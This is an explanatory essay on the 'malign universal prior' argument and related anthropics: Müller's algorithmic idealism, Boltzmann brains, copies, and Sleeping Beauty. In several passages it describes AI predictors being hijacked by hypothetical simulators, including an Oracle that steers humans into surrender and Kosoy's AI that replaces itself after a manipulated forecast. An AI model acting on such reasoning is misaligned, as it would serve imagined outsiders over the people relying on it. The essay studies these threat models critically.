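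Xu guesses that one decision in a thousand is important and that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a version of the prior that favours the simulators, which gives a saving of 30 to 40 bits. Ignoring stars and dust could save far more. If Anna is the only person in the visible universe who uses the prior, the simulators save nearly all of the 278 bits for locating a brain. If 2^60 people use it, they save 60 fewer. With s a little over 300, the simulators win comfortably at 128 bits and lose by thousands at 8,000, so the estimates don't settle the matter.

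There is also a limit on s. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, observes that a program containing a definition of intelligence could use it to locate the predictor without any simulators. In the first case of the table, if 180 bits were enough to define "someone making an important decision with the universal prior", a program could find Anna with 180 + 1,200 = 1,380 bits, 20 fewer than the simulators need. For the simulators to win, a universe in which someone who can find such people evolves must take fewer bits to specify than a definition of such people.

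Wyeth also quotes a version from Dai that relies on the number of replicas instead of short programs. The simulators' universe has our laws but a different starting state, and they build a trillion physical replicas of Anna's planet, with hidden machines that can interfere at crucial moments. Each replica has about as much weight as the original, so together they have far more. After interfering with one replica, the simulators can stop it and start another from the current state of an undisturbed one. The replicas' share of the weight therefore doesn't fall as Anna continues to see nothing odd. Dai's version assumes that civilisations like hers fairly often build such replicas.

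### Whether simulators could do it

The simulators would have to know where in their universe to write their output. *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like* objects that nothing inside a computed universe is evidence about the output rule, so the inhabitants could only guess, and acting on the guess would mean disturbing things they value. Christiano replied in the comments that the physics program is in no better position, because it needs a very unusual rule to read the magnetic state of one hard drive on a moving planet. He added that the simulators can write the same stream in many likely places at once, such as the highest-energy collisions in their universe or star-sized clumps of matter. These places only have to cover more of the prior's weight on output rules than a camera whose builders never thought about the question.

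This reply seems right, because it doesn't require the simulators to know the true rule, but they still can't reach some of the simplest places, such as a cell whose output starts at step zero, long before anyone evolves. Xu answers that a pointer to Anna also has to skip a very long time, and that some enormous numbers have short descriptions.

The simulators would also have to reason about a prior that nobody can compute. nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, points out that the simulators live in a computed universe and so can't simulate anyone who uses M exactly. They could simulate a person who uses a computable approximation, but what they write affects M and may not affect the approximation. A practical approximation would probably avoid slow programs, and a program that must run until a civilisation evolves is extremely slow.

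An approximation that did run such programs would create a different problem. A simulation of its user would contain the simulators' own program, and so a second set of simulators running later than the first. As in Wolpert's theorem, the simulation lags behind what it describes. The first simulators may have written a bit of their output long before they see the user read it.

A commenter replied that people often influence a process they could never reproduce. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess what will win its trust without being able to reproduce the government. nostalgebraist answered that small errors can have large effects in a system that refers to itself, much as ignoring the thin layer of air next to a wing makes the calculated forces on the whole wing wrong.

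The objection is weaker before anyone uses M. Until someone in Anna's world first consults it, nothing there depends on its predictions, so an ordinary computation can reproduce her data. During that time, the simulators need only a rough idea of how she would react to a forecast. Once she has used M, every program that continues her record must supply the answers she received, which takes the physics program as many bits as it takes the simulators.

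Simulators with different aims might also compete and cancel out each other's influence. Xu replies that the simplest civilisation could dominate any given version of the prior. A hundred equally simple ones could each act with a probability of 1%, which would reduce each one's influence by about 7 bits, and Christiano expects that they would bargain. Cancellation doesn't matter if Anna only wants to know whether she is simulated, because simulators who pull her forecasts in opposite directions all add weight to the hypothesis that she is.

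All these bit counts depend on the choice of universal machine. A lead of 100 bits is not much larger than the 64-bit allowance that Hutter considered reasonable, and a machine with a short code for human sense organs could reverse it. Xu thinks this dependence could help the simulators, who can concentrate on people whose choice of machine gives the simulators an advantage. A possible defence is to let precise details of history determine the machine, so that outsiders can't predict it without a simulation that takes a great deal of computation.

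Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives the usual response that different universal priors converge with more data. If the simulators are 100 bits ahead and the physics program is right, the loss bound limits Anna's future losses to about 100 bits. That is acceptable if each mistake does little harm, but the simulators would save their false forecast for a decision she can't reverse.

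In Filan's 2022 interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI safety, describes an AI that predicts with a universal prior and comes to expect a disaster unless it replaces itself with a different AI. It replaces itself, and the evidence that refutes the forecast arrives too late. Forecasts about options that nobody takes are even worse, because they are never checked against evidence.

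Wyeth, formerly a sceptic, has only partly changed his mind. He now accepts that M has no built-in weighting towards data that reach someone computing a prediction, although anyone who uses a prior is in that position. Simulators who look for predictors would take this into account, and M gives their output more weight as a result. Wyeth compares the reasoning to "I think, therefore God exists". He still doubts that the simulators would succeed, since they must evolve early enough for their date to have a short description, have vast computing power, and care about other universes. He guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

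### The simulation argument again

Matolcsi thinks program lengths distract from the main point. In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), humans in a dispute with aliens consult a superintelligent Oracle that always gives its honest forecast. They ask whether their president will approve of the outcome in ten years if they go to war, and if they give in. On ordinary evidence, the humans would win a war, and it would turn out better than giving in.

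But short simulations of an Oracle at such a moment take little computing power, so there may be millions for every real case. The Oracle concludes that it is probably in one. It also calculates that most simulators have values closer to the aliens', so they would show it an approving president only if the humans gave in. It therefore predicts that the president will approve if the humans give in, and they surrender.

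This is close to Bostrom's argument, with a motive added for the simulators. Matolcsi holds that the version based on program length has the same structure. Instead of many simulations, it can use a single simulation in a place with a short description, and simulators with a short program take the role of simulators with a large universe. The correspondence seems sound, but the two versions need different support. Bostrom's version requires a reason to think that simulations outnumber real cases. One simulation is enough for the program-length version, but its answer depends on which machine we use to measure length.

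The Oracle's odds of being in a simulation can differ from the humans'. A farmer whose planet goes to the aliens argues that nobody would simulate his life in detail just to influence an Oracle. The Oracle agrees that this would be a good argument if there were more to him than the one sentence it has heard him say.

Matolcsi thinks the humans' main mistake was asking for a probability when they needed an expected value. A decision about the border affects whole planets if the war is real, but very little if they are in a short simulation that is about to end. Matolcsi thinks he is probably in a simulation himself while he writes about simulations, but he would not bet $100 on seeing proof of it, because the money is worth far more if he is not in one.

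A review below Xu's post also argues that the problem isn't limited to M. It tells a story in which seven wizards summon a being of godlike intelligence to save their world. The being soon understands that world, but not why it is itself rather than a milkmaid or a clump of water in the sea. The hypothesis that someone is simulating its point of view explains this, so the being comes to serve the simulators. The review predicts the same for any powerful reasoner that prefers simple explanations and states its hypotheses in terms of its own observations. In the terms used here, the problem is that the physics program needs extra bits for a pointer.

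### Asking which computations the world runs

Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), try to do without the pointer and give another reason to distrust it. If someone throws a towel over a robot's camera, every pixel goes black. The rule "the laws of physics change when all the pixels are black" is a short addition to a theory of what the camera shows, but it is absurdly contrived as a theory of the world, because the laws would have to single out one camera.

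In their theory, a hypothesis describes the physical world from outside, including how the world's state depends on the outputs of programs. The agent knows its own program, which for Anna is the procedure S. She asks which inputs the world runs S on. If the hypothesis is true, she can expect to observe those inputs.

This requires a test for whether a world runs a given program. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and nobody knows which. If the world would be exactly the same either way, nothing in it needs to be running the program. But if a lamp would certainly be on for 1 and off for 0, something in the world must be running it. In an intermediate case, the lamp has a 90% probability of being on if the output is 1 and a 20% probability if it is 0. The two probability distributions overlap by 20% (lamp on) plus 10% (lamp off), so the probability that the world doesn't run the program is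 at most 30%.

The test doesn't work if one assigns ordinary probabilities to the program's outputs, so Kosoy and Appel use an "infra-Bayesian" method, in which one considers a set of probability distributions and chooses the policy with the best worst case over the set.

The physics hypothesis no longer needs 500 bits to specify where Anna's senses are, and the simulators gain nothing by writing in a place that is easy to describe. Kosoy and Appel conclude that hypotheses with simulators remain possible but are no longer overwhelmingly likely. A world that ran S on every possible input would fit any observations, but it would have little influence on Anna's choice because everything would happen there whatever she did. Kosoy also conjectures in the interview that observers of this kind who live in the same universe would have to agree. If so, the Oracle and the farmer could not reach different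 conclusions about whether they are in a simulation.

Nobody can yet redo the table under this theory, because in 2021 it still lacked a natural simplicity prior and any proof that such an agent learns well. It also had an awkward consequence called the monotonicity principle, under which running more computations can never make things worse. For an agent that cares only about its own experience, another copy of itself is never bad, and death is the worst possible outcome, even worse than endless pain. A year later, Kosoy, reviewing *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, called this the strongest objection and said every known solution meant accepting something strange. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) presents a version without this principle.

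### What Anna should expect

Suppose M is the right prior and the simulators win by 100 bits. One group of simulators has a 1,400-bit program that outputs 1 next, and two rival groups each have a 1,401-bit program that outputs 0. If Anna commits to the shortest program, she is certain she will see 1, and the first group controls her forecast completely. If she sums over all the programs instead, each outcome gets a probability of about one half.

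Commitment has an advantage if the physics program is the shortest, because Anna then ignores the simulators altogether, while the sum still gives them a tiny weight. But she can't be sure which program is shortest.

If exactly one unknown program produces her observations, Anna should be almost certain that she is simulated and unsure by whom. On the ensemble view, almost all of her measure is split among the three groups of simulators, in shares of a half, a quarter and a quarter, and about 2^(−101) remains in the physics program. Matolcsi's advice to act as if unsimulated is hard to follow on either view, because Anna's choice would have to matter more than 10^30 times as much in the physics program as in the simulations. That is conceivable if the future of a whole universe depends on the choice, but not for most of her choices.

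Her policy may also affect the weights. Xu notes that if everyone who understood the argument refused to base decisions on the universal prior, simulators would gain nothing by writing to them. Fewer civilisations would then try, so the 20-bit figure for the decision to write would rise.

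## Starting from the observer's state instead of a world, 2017 to 2026

Simulators could mislead Anna because her forecasts come from M, while the program she is in determines what she sees. The physicist Markus Müller has proposed a theory in which no program or world produces her experience, and the universal prior itself sets the chances of what she sees next. UDASSA also puts the prior on experiences, but it doesn't give the odds of what comes next, which Müller's theory is meant to do.

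The theory first circulated in 2017 in *Law without law*, and Müller now calls it algorithmic idealism. Müller (2024), in *Algorithmic idealism*, introduces it with a dying patient who has paid a company to scan her brain after death and run it in a simulated world. She asks her doctor whether she will really wake up there. The doctor, a former physicist, calls this a non-question because a human being is here now, a computer will run a simulation later, and there is nothing else to know. Asking the simulated woman would not help, because she would remember the hospital and say yes whether the patient had woken up or had died and left behind a clone with false memories. Müller thinks a theory should still be able to tell the patient what to expect.

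### States and chances

An observer state is a string of bits that records everything in an observer at one moment, including unconscious memories. *Law without law* has three postulates.

1. Having a first-person perspective means being in some observer state at each moment. The states correspond one to one with the finite strings of bits.
2. An observer in state x will next be in state x0 or x1. The chance of the bit a is P(a|x), where P is the universal prior M, rescaled so that the two chances add up to 1.
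3. The theory predicts only what is true for every choice of universal machine. No external world or law of physics enters at this level.

The usual division gives the chance that a longer string of bits y comes next:

P(y|x) = P(xy) / P(x).

These probabilities are supposed to be objective chances, not beliefs. An insect crawling towards the edge of a table has a high chance of falling even if it is too simple to believe anything.

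Müller's *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026) replaces this list with two looser postulates. The first is that everything there is to say about an agent at a given moment depends on its state, and the second is that a universal method of induction gives the objective chance of each next state. The version with strings of bits is then just one possible model, which Müller calls the bit model.

If a brain on a planet and a computer both contain Anna's state x, the theory does not determine which one she is, because she is x itself. Müller first says that an observer is, in a sense, all of her copies at once, but then retracts this as "a void statement".

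This is close to the ensemble view but differs from it about the future. In Müller's theory, the next bit is the result of a random experiment for Anna, so she doesn't have a successor for each possible next bit.

Müller gives two reasons for using the universal prior, M. One is that it needs only the structure of computation, which is available before we know anything about physics. The other is that prediction with M works wherever a program can compute the laws, so we might extend it to cases that physics doesn't cover. The second reason shows only that M predicts well in a world like ours, so the theory still has to assume that M could produce experience without a world.

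### How a world appears

If there is no world, why does Anna seem to live in one? Müller's main theorem is about any probability law μ that a program can compute. Let K(μ) be the length of the shortest program that generates streams according to μ. If Anna's state keeps growing and she never forgets anything, then

P{ P(b|x₁…xₙ) − μ(b|x₁…xₙ) → 0 for b = 0 and b = 1 } ≥ 2^(−K(μ)).

The probability that her chances come to match those of μ in the long run is at least 2^(−K(μ)). This bound is about a thousand times higher for a law whose program is 10 bits shorter.

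The proof starts from the usual result about prediction. If a law μ produces the data, then with probability 1 M's forecasts approach μ's probabilities. Let S be the set of streams on which this happens, so μ(S) = 1. The program for μ contributes to M, so M gives every string, and every set of streams, at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that μ gives it. P therefore gives S a probability of at least 2^(−K(μ)), which means that a law may emerge even when M produces the data.

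Once this has happened, Anna can predict her experience as if it were the output of the program for μ. Many things happen in the program's working memory that she doesn't see. She may call this computation her universe. If she works backwards, she finds simpler and simpler states until she reaches the program's simple starting state, which Müller compares to the Big Bang.

A simple law can produce complicated experiences, because the program also reads random bits. The theory therefore predicts simple laws with complicated results, which is broadly what physicists find.

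The theorem doesn't imply that Anna should expect a universe as rich as ours. If the physics program has 20,000 bits, the bound for our laws is 2^(−20,000), and the bound for the law "always output 0" is far higher, though nobody in a stream of zeros would wonder about it. Müller also doesn't know whether, with total probability 1, an observer's chances settle down to some computable law. He does prove a weaker result without that gap. If a program can check a property of Anna's state, and the property can always hold for one more step and has held at every step so far, then the chance that it fails at the next step tends to zero as her record grows.

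### Other people and probabilistic zombies

Bob is a pattern in the world that Anna seems to inhabit, and her world gives probabilities for what will happen to the record in his brain. Müller calls these P_3rd, for third person. But the second postulate also gives Bob's state its own chances, which Müller calls P_1st. If Anna sees that Bob is almost certain to watch the sun rise tomorrow, does Bob himself have a high chance of seeing it?

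Usually he does. If Bob's record keeps growing and loses nothing, the difference between P_3rd and P_1st tends to zero with P_3rd probability 1. Anna's world is computable, so it generates Bob's record by a computable law, and M's predictions approach those of that law as the record grows. In this sense Anna and Bob come to share a world, although the theory does not assume one.

The agreement can fail if Bob's state contains too little information. Suppose it takes 20,000 bits to describe the laws of Anna's world and Bob's place in it, but only 500 to describe his state. Programs much shorter than 20,000 bits then produce his state and continue it in some other way, so his chances need not match those in Anna's world. Müller first called such an observer a probabilistic zombie but now prefers "changeling", because nothing in the theory implies that the observer lacks consciousness. The comparison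 of lengths is a conjecture that he supports with an informal argument.

*Algorithmic Idealism* gives a stranger example. A computer on your desk simulates a simple world, and one of its inhabitants, Charlie, has a state detailed enough to reveal that world's laws. You then put a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit next to her house, and the Charlie on the screen is surprised to see it. But just before the rabbit appeared, her state was the same as it would have been without your intervention, so the chances that follow from it are the same too, and a future without rabbits is still more likely. According to Müller, the Charlie you knew probably goes on living in her old world. The one on the screen is a replacement who remembers the same past and may be just as conscious.

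### Boltzmann brains

Suppose Anna remembers a long life on a planet, and the universe also contains 10^90 Boltzmann brains in her exact state, x. An ordinary day would add the bits z to her state, and the chaos around a Boltzmann brain would add the bits y. If every observer in state x counts equally, y is about 10^90 times more likely than z. Müller instead compares P(z|x) with P(y|x), and the number of brains appears in neither.

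We can treat M as a mixture of laws. After x, the influence of a law m is proportional to

2^(−K(m)) · m(x),

which is its prior weight times the probability it gave to x. One law follows the woman on the planet. To get a law that follows a Boltzmann brain, a program must first find one. It could search the universe for any record of an observer, but the probability that it would find x in particular is minute. It could also search for x itself, but then the program has to contain a description of x, which makes it long. In both cases, Müller concludes, the planet dominates, so Anna should expect an ordinary day.

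The second comparison is closer than it looks, because the planet law also has to account for x. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this law takes 20,000 bits and gives the accidents of Anna's life a probability of 2^(−100,000,000). Its influence is then 2^(−100,020,000). But the law and the accidents together also give a short description of x, about 100,020,000 bits long. A program that searches for x could use that description and might need only 500 more bits, in which case the planet law leads by 500 bits rather than many millions.

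That is still a factor of 2^500, and more brains would not reduce it. A program that follows the second or the thousandth brain it finds needs extra bits to specify which one, so all 10^90 together add little more than the first does. What happens to the Boltzmann brains is therefore a poor guide to what anyone in state x will experience, which makes them probabilistic zombies. If Müller is right, cosmologists also can't reject a theory of the universe on the grounds that it predicts too many Boltzmann brains.

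### Copies and simulations

If someone copies Anna and the copies wake in a blue room and a green room, her chance of finding herself in each room depends on how simply that experience continues her state x. The chances need not be equal just because each room holds one copy. *Algorithmic Idealism* describes a case in which a device makes infinitely many copies, perhaps at different times, and each differs slightly more from the original than the one before. The copies cannot all have equal shares, but P(y|x) still has a value once we choose the universal machine that defines P. With two rooms, the experiences take about equally many bits to describe, and choosing a different universal machine could easily reverse a small difference, so the theory gives Anna no firm odds for a single copying.

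Müller's answer to the dying patient is "be hopeful". In his view she is her state, and she can go on experiencing things even if no object in the hospital's world contains that state. But she is unlikely to wake up in a complicated paradise made to suit her, because such a world would take many bits to describe. She may also have wasted her money, since the simulated world exists as a mathematical object whether or not the company runs it.

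Müller draws the same conclusion about any closed simulation, one that receives no information from outside after it starts. A simple simulated world contributes to M because its program is short, and running the program doesn't make it shorter. Starting or stopping a closed simulation therefore neither creates nor kills anyone. Müller even sees no ethical problem in running a closed simulation in which people suffer, and compares this to watching a documentary about a war. If the programmers intervene or talk to the inhabitants, the programmers' world becomes part of the best explanation of what the inhabitants experience. The programmers' choices then affect what the inhabitants are likely to experience, so treating them cruelly harms them.

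Acting on this would be reckless. If the theory is wrong, the people in a closed simulation suffer because someone started it, and their cries would be the same either way.

Müller also rejects the simulation argument's inference that if there are many simulated people, Anna is probably one of them. He sees no difference between living in unsimulated reality and living in a perfectly accurate closed simulation of it. Anna can still ask whether she is about to see signs of a simulation, such as the Moon turning into a laughing face. Müller expects induction to make this unlikely, but says that this still needs a rigorous proof. Christiano's argument about simulators matters for that proof because if their programs have most of the weight in M, induction predicts whatever they write. In most theories Anna's forecast would then be false, but in Müller's theory she would probably see what they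 wrote.

### Wigner's friend

Müller's case for a new theory depends partly on a puzzle from quantum physics. In 1961, Eugene Wigner imagined a friend in a sealed laboratory who measures a particle and either sees a flash or doesn't. Wigner is outside, and quantum theory seems to require him to describe the friend and the particle as a combination of both results, even though the friend has already seen one.

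Kok-Wei Bong and colleagues extended the puzzle in 2020. Two friends each measure one of a pair of entangled particles. Outside each laboratory, another observer either asks the friend for the result or reverses the friend's measurement, erasing the result, and then measures the particle in a different way. If quantum theory describes such an experiment correctly, at least one of three assumptions is false: that an observed event is a fact for everyone, that a choice made far away doesn't affect the probabilities here, and that free choices are uncorrelated with earlier events. If the last two are true, no single probability distribution covers what all four people observe.

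Caroline Jones and Müller argue in *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* that a similar problem arises without quantum physics. The problem, which they call Restriction A, is that a physical theory cannot always give joint probabilities for all agents' observations. In one of their examples, a machine copies a woman called Freya, and one copy wakes in a blue room and the other in a green one. The experimenters then erase both memories and merge the copies into one. In the 2026 talk *Algorithmic idealism*, Müller points out that Freya cannot use classical physics to work out what colour to expect. An outside observer can't measure the probability by repeating the experiment either, because every run contains one blue room and one green.

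A critic can reply that classical physics leaves nothing out, because it predicts both observations, one for each copy. Only the question "Which will I see?" remains, and Adlam would say that nothing settles it. Müller finds it absurd to say nothing about it, because a person who goes through the experiment will see some colour. But two people will each see a colour, so this doesn't show that Freya has a single future with a definite chance. The analogy is therefore looser than the shared name suggests. In the quantum case, the lack of a distribution follows from a theorem and two assumptions about choices, while in Freya's case it depends on treating two later people as one.

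The point is stronger for Boltzmann brains. A cosmological theory can estimate the numbers of Boltzmann brains and ordinary brains, but it doesn't determine what Anna should expect without a further rule, such as the indifference principle. Jones and Müller argue that this principle has less support than it seems and that other plausible rules lead to very different conclusions. The claim that a certain cosmology makes us Boltzmann brains therefore depends on both the cosmology and a rule. Müller's own verdict also depends on a rule he chose, P(y|x).

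### Which machine, and which string

Müller uses his third postulate to answer the question of which universal machine is the right one. Newton's physics fixes what will happen, quantum theory fixes only the probabilities, and Müller's theory fixes only a family of probability distributions, one for each machine. These distributions agree in the long run, so whichever machine Anna picks, a regularity she has observed often enough will probably continue.

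But under the postulate, no forecast of Anna's next few moments holds for every universal machine, not even the forecast that she won't see what a Boltzmann brain sees. For any state x and any continuation y, however bizarre, one can build a universal machine that favours y, as with the wrapped physics program. This machine prints x followed by y if its input begins with 0, and runs ordinary programs only after twenty ones. On it, the chance of y after x is greater than 99.999%.

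Müller acknowledges this freedom to choose the machine, but replies that one must choose it once and keep it as the bits arrive. Claims about the long run then still hold, but advice about the near future requires us to exclude machines with somebody's whole life built in, which again requires a criterion for which machines are natural. Even on an ordinary machine, predictions approach certainty slowly. After n ones in a row, the probability that the next bit is 0 is usually of order 1/n, but it is much higher when n has a short description.

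The choice of code for the states causes less trouble. Swapping 0s and 1s changes the string for each state and the probabilities that any one machine assigns, but the family of distributions from all machines stays the same. Müller proves this for every reversible, computable recoding that keeps the length of each string and maps the beginning of a string to the beginning of its new version.

The theorem does not cover a choice between a coarse and a fine scan of a brain, because the two strings have different lengths. For such cases Müller again relies on the long run, in which any computable way of reading out a growing record should give the same chances as physics, even if the record is not of a brain. For example, if you were a record of all matter within a kilometre of sea level, described in cubes a billionth of a metre wide, the theory would predict for you roughly what physics predicts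 for the Earth.

### Forgetting

Each state in the bit model contains all the earlier ones, so the model cannot describe observers who forget, as people do. Müller calls the postulates above deficient for this reason, and in 2026 he was still working on a version that allows forgetting.

The gap could change the theory's predictions considerably, because the chances depend only on the observer's present state. If Anna sees a coin land heads and then loses every trace of it, she returns to the same state she was in before. Her chances must also return to what they were, so she may see tails when she looks again. A friend who has kept watching the coin expects her to see heads. If a theory with forgetting keeps Müller's principle, the friend's probabilities for what Anna will see would differ from Anna's own, as they do for Charlie.

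The bit model also makes it impossible to experience one's own death, because every state has a successor. If a meteorite has a 99% chance of hitting Bob, Anna will probably see him die, but Bob will always pass into another state and remember his life. Müller thinks this is probably because the model doesn't account for forgetting. He speculates that death might erase most of Bob's memory, so that his path through the states would begin again somewhere else.

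Müller also hopes that forgetting will explain some of quantum physics. In a Bell test, two distant experimenters choose settings and compare results. A certain combination of the correlations between their results is at most 2 if the results have local classical causes, and at most 2√2 (about 2.83) in quantum theory. In Müller's example, the causes are classical, but one experimenter falls back into her earlier state in half of the runs and never remembers them. The runs she remembers give a value of 4, so forgetting could break the classical limit, but this value exceeds the quantum limit too. Ordinary classical physics gives the same value if someone discards a suitably chosen half of the results. Müller calls the result preliminary because it rests on too many assumptions.

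### What could count against the theory

*Algorithmic Idealism* lists several ways the theory could fail. The theory might turn out to predict large fluctuations in the laws of nature, which we don't observe, or a world without any of the peculiar statistics of quantum physics. It also agrees with physics only if a program can compute the probabilities of the results of any experiment, and nobody has found a process for which this is impossible.

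Two other tests are private, because only the person who undergoes them could learn the result. One is to agree to be copied into a simulation and see what happens. The other is death, which everyone will face, though Müller concedes that "you might forget on the way what you are actually testing".

Public successes do little to favor the theory over ordinary physics. For long records in a computable world, the two provably agree, so every success is equally good evidence for a real world in which induction works. Müller replies that the theory explains why there are simple laws, while physics assumes them. This is a real difference, but the explanation comes from the weights 2^(−length) in the second postulate, so the theory replaces one assumption about simplicity with another. Deriving the quantum limit of 2.83 from a version of the theory with forgetting, without assuming quantum theory,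 would be much better evidence.

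## Whether extra copies add probability, 2018 to 2024

In Müller's theory, the number of Boltzmann brains in Anna's state makes almost no difference to what she should expect. People who use the universal prior without the rest of that theory disagree about whether this is also true of ordinary copies. They mostly accept the same prior and examples, but make different assumptions about how a program singles out one copy among many.

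### An index or a coordinate

Suppose two theories have equally long programs, but one contains a single Anna and the other contains 1,024 copies of her, all with the same experience so far. Is the second theory more likely because it contains more people she could be?

A pointer can work as an index. It describes what all the Annas have in common and then gives a number that says which one to read. With a single Anna, no number is needed. With 1,024, each number takes log2 1,024 = 10 bits, so the 1,024 pointers together have

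1,024 × 2^(−10) = 1

times the weight of the single pointer, and the odds stay even.

A pointer can instead give coordinates. If both theories describe a region with V places, an address takes log2 V bits, whatever the other places contain. One Anna has a weight of 1/V and N Annas have N/V, so with N = 1,024 the crowded theory is 1,024 times more likely. But if the extra Annas live in extra space, every address gets 10 bits longer and the odds are even again, because with coordinates the weight depends on the density of copies, not their number.

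| Pointer | One copy | N copies in the same region | N copies in a region N times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coordinates | 1 | N | 1 |

The index gives the same odds as SSA with a reference class that contains only people with exactly Anna's experience. Coordinates in a fixed region give the same odds as SIA.

Finney's claim that copies count and Christiano's verdict on the splitting computer both rely on coordinates. *Boltzmann Brains and Within-model vs. Between-models Probability* treats each copy as a separate program with its own pointer, and concludes that even infinitely many copies get only a limited amount of probability. A 2023 account of UDASSA assumes that the pointer searches for a pattern. If that pattern is the circuit's layout, a computer two atoms thick is no easier to find than one that is one atom thick, so thickness adds no probability, contrary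 to Christiano's view.

M includes both kinds of pointer, so whether extra copies add probability can depend on how many there are. A brain's address in the visible universe takes about 278 bits. Suppose code for recognising Annas and counting them is 200 bits longer than code for reading a brain at a given address. The index pointer to a single Anna is then 78 bits shorter than the coordinate pointer. Extra copies add weight only through coordinates, so they make almost no difference until there are about 2^78 of them, after which the weight grows in proportion to their number. If recognising Annas takes 300 extra bits instead of 200, the coordinate pointer is shorter even for a single Anna, and the weight grows roughly in proportion to the number of copies from the start. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and both depend on the universal machine.

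### Sleeping Beauty

The well-known Sleeping Beauty puzzle is a simple case of the disagreement. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and researchers toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, after erasing her memory of the first waking. All the wakings feel the same to her. The question is how confident she should be, when she wakes, that the coin landed heads.

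Halfers answer 1/2, because the coin is fair and she has learned only that she is awake, which she knew would happen. Thirders answer 1/3, because if the researchers run the experiment 1,000 times, about 500 wakings will follow heads and 1,000 will follow tails, so a third of all wakings will follow heads.

Program lengths can give either answer. Let one bit specify the coin.

| Situation | Weight with an index | Weight with a day |
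|---|---|---|
| Heads, Monday | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Tails, Monday | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Tails, Tuesday | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Heads, Tuesday | – | 1/4, but she is asleep |

An index of wakings needs a second bit only after tails, when there are two wakings to tell apart, so heads gets probability 1/2. A pointer that always names a day needs two bits in every case. One of the four possible pointers picks out a day when Beauty is asleep, so it doesn't output her waking experience. Three equally likely pointers remain, and only one is for heads, so heads gets 1/3.

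The index reproduces the position of David Lewis, the most prominent halfer. If Beauty learns that it is Monday, she rules out the Tuesday waking, and her credence in heads rises to (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3. The researchers need the result only on Tuesday, so they could toss the coin on Monday night, in which case she would be giving two-to-one odds on heads for a fair coin that hasn't been tossed yet.

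The fourth row of the table has a counterpart in recent philosophy. In *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, Ackermans (2026) supposes that Beauty dreams, and that while dreaming she has a credence of 1/2 in heads. Using only principles that Lewis's followers accept, Ackermans argues that her credence must fall below 1/2 when she wakes and takes into account that the researchers have woken her today. With two further assumptions about her credences while dreaming, it falls to exactly 1/3. For example, if she gives all four rows equal credence while dreaming, waking rules out "heads, Tuesday" and leaves three equally likely rows, only one of which is heads. Ackermans also argues that a defence of the halfer position published by Schwarz in 2025 fails, so the dispute is still open.

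*Solomonoff Induction and Sleeping Beauty* gives an argument for 1/3 that does not fix the form of the pointer. If Beauty knows that the coin landed heads, she knows that it is Monday, so "heads" alone identifies that waking. Likewise, "Tuesday" alone identifies the second waking after tails. Identifying the Monday waking after tails takes two facts, which adds a bit to the description, but the facts can be stated in either order, as "tails, and also Monday" or "Monday, and also tails". Each of these descriptions has half the weight of a one-fact description, so together they give this waking the same weight as each of the others, which makes all three equally likely.

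The count omits some descriptions. "Monday, and also heads" identifies the heads waking too, and "tails, and also Tuesday" identifies the Tuesday waking. With all six descriptions included, the three wakings have weights of 3/4, 1/2 and 3/4, so the probability of heads is 3/8, which is neither camp's answer.

The difference grows with the number of wakings. If tails leads to N wakings, and descriptions that start with the coin get half the weight while those that start with the day get the other half, the probability of heads is 1/4 + 1/(4N). For a thousand wakings that is about 25%, while a thirder would say 1/1,001. The post's writer later withdrew the argument because it doesn't extend to large numbers of observers.

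### The presumptuous philosopher

In a thought experiment of Bostrom's, physicists have narrowed the possible theories of the universe to two, which fit the evidence equally well. The second implies a trillion times as many observers as the first. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them, but a philosopher who accepts SIA tells them it is unnecessary because the second theory is already a trillion times more likely.

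Most people find the philosopher's confidence absurd, and the universal prior seems to support them. The theories stay at even odds if observers are located by an index, or if they are located by coordinates and the second universe is simply larger. The philosopher is right only if the additional observers are in the same space, and then the physicists would probably have noticed them.

An intermediate answer gives copy number k a weight of 1/k, because writing the number k takes about log2 k bits. A trillion copies then have about 28 times the weight of one, but a trillion trillion have only about twice the weight of a trillion. The odds therefore depend on the sizes of both populations and not just on their ratio, which is a trillion to one in both cases. The calculation also leaves out the bits that mark where a number ends. With those bits included, extra copies can raise a theory's weight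 by at most a constant factor, however many there are.

*Solomonoff Induction and Sleeping Beauty* defends the philosopher with another story. A being called Omega tells you that a minute ago there were a trillion trillion trillion people, and that it then tossed a fair coin. On tails it did nothing, but on heads it killed everyone except a trillion people chosen at random. You are alive, and your chance of surviving heads was one in a trillion trillion, so the coin almost certainly landed tails. According to the post, the philosopher's case is the same in every relevant respect.

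The two cases differ in a way that may matter. You existed before Omega pressed the button and faced a known risk, and a friend watching you would draw the same conclusion from your survival. In the philosopher's case, nobody was waiting to exist. Under Adlam's distinction, your uncertainty after the button press is superficial, a kind that an outsider could share. Her view doesn't support treating the philosopher's argument the same way.

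A person can also act like the philosopher without sharing his belief. Tomasik, in *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, argues that more copies of you can do more good, since they all choose alike. Suppose Anna gives the two theories even odds and is deciding whether to help a neighbour. Under the second theory, a trillion Annas each help a neighbour, so that theory dominates her decision as much as if she thought it a trillion times likelier. Extra copies don't always multiply the benefit, however. In Dai's die case, all the copies affect a single payment to one family.

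*Boltzmann Brains and Within-model vs. Between-models Probability* compares a common-sense universe, which contains one copy of your experience, with a universe that contains 10^100 copies but whose laws take 20 more bits to describe. If each copy adds probability, the second universe is favoured by about 10^94 to one. If the copies share a fixed weight, the first is favoured by about a million to one, which seems much more sensible.

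But the pointer that produces this result also penalises large universes. The penalty looks like the logarithm of the number of stars, although people usually apply Occam's razor only to the laws, regardless of how many stars they produce. The post leaves open whether this is a defect. In practice the penalty is small. Picking out the Sun takes 75 bits among all stars and about 38 among the roughly 200 billion in our galaxy. A theory without the other galaxies would save only the 37-bit difference and would still have to produce the light that seems to come from them.

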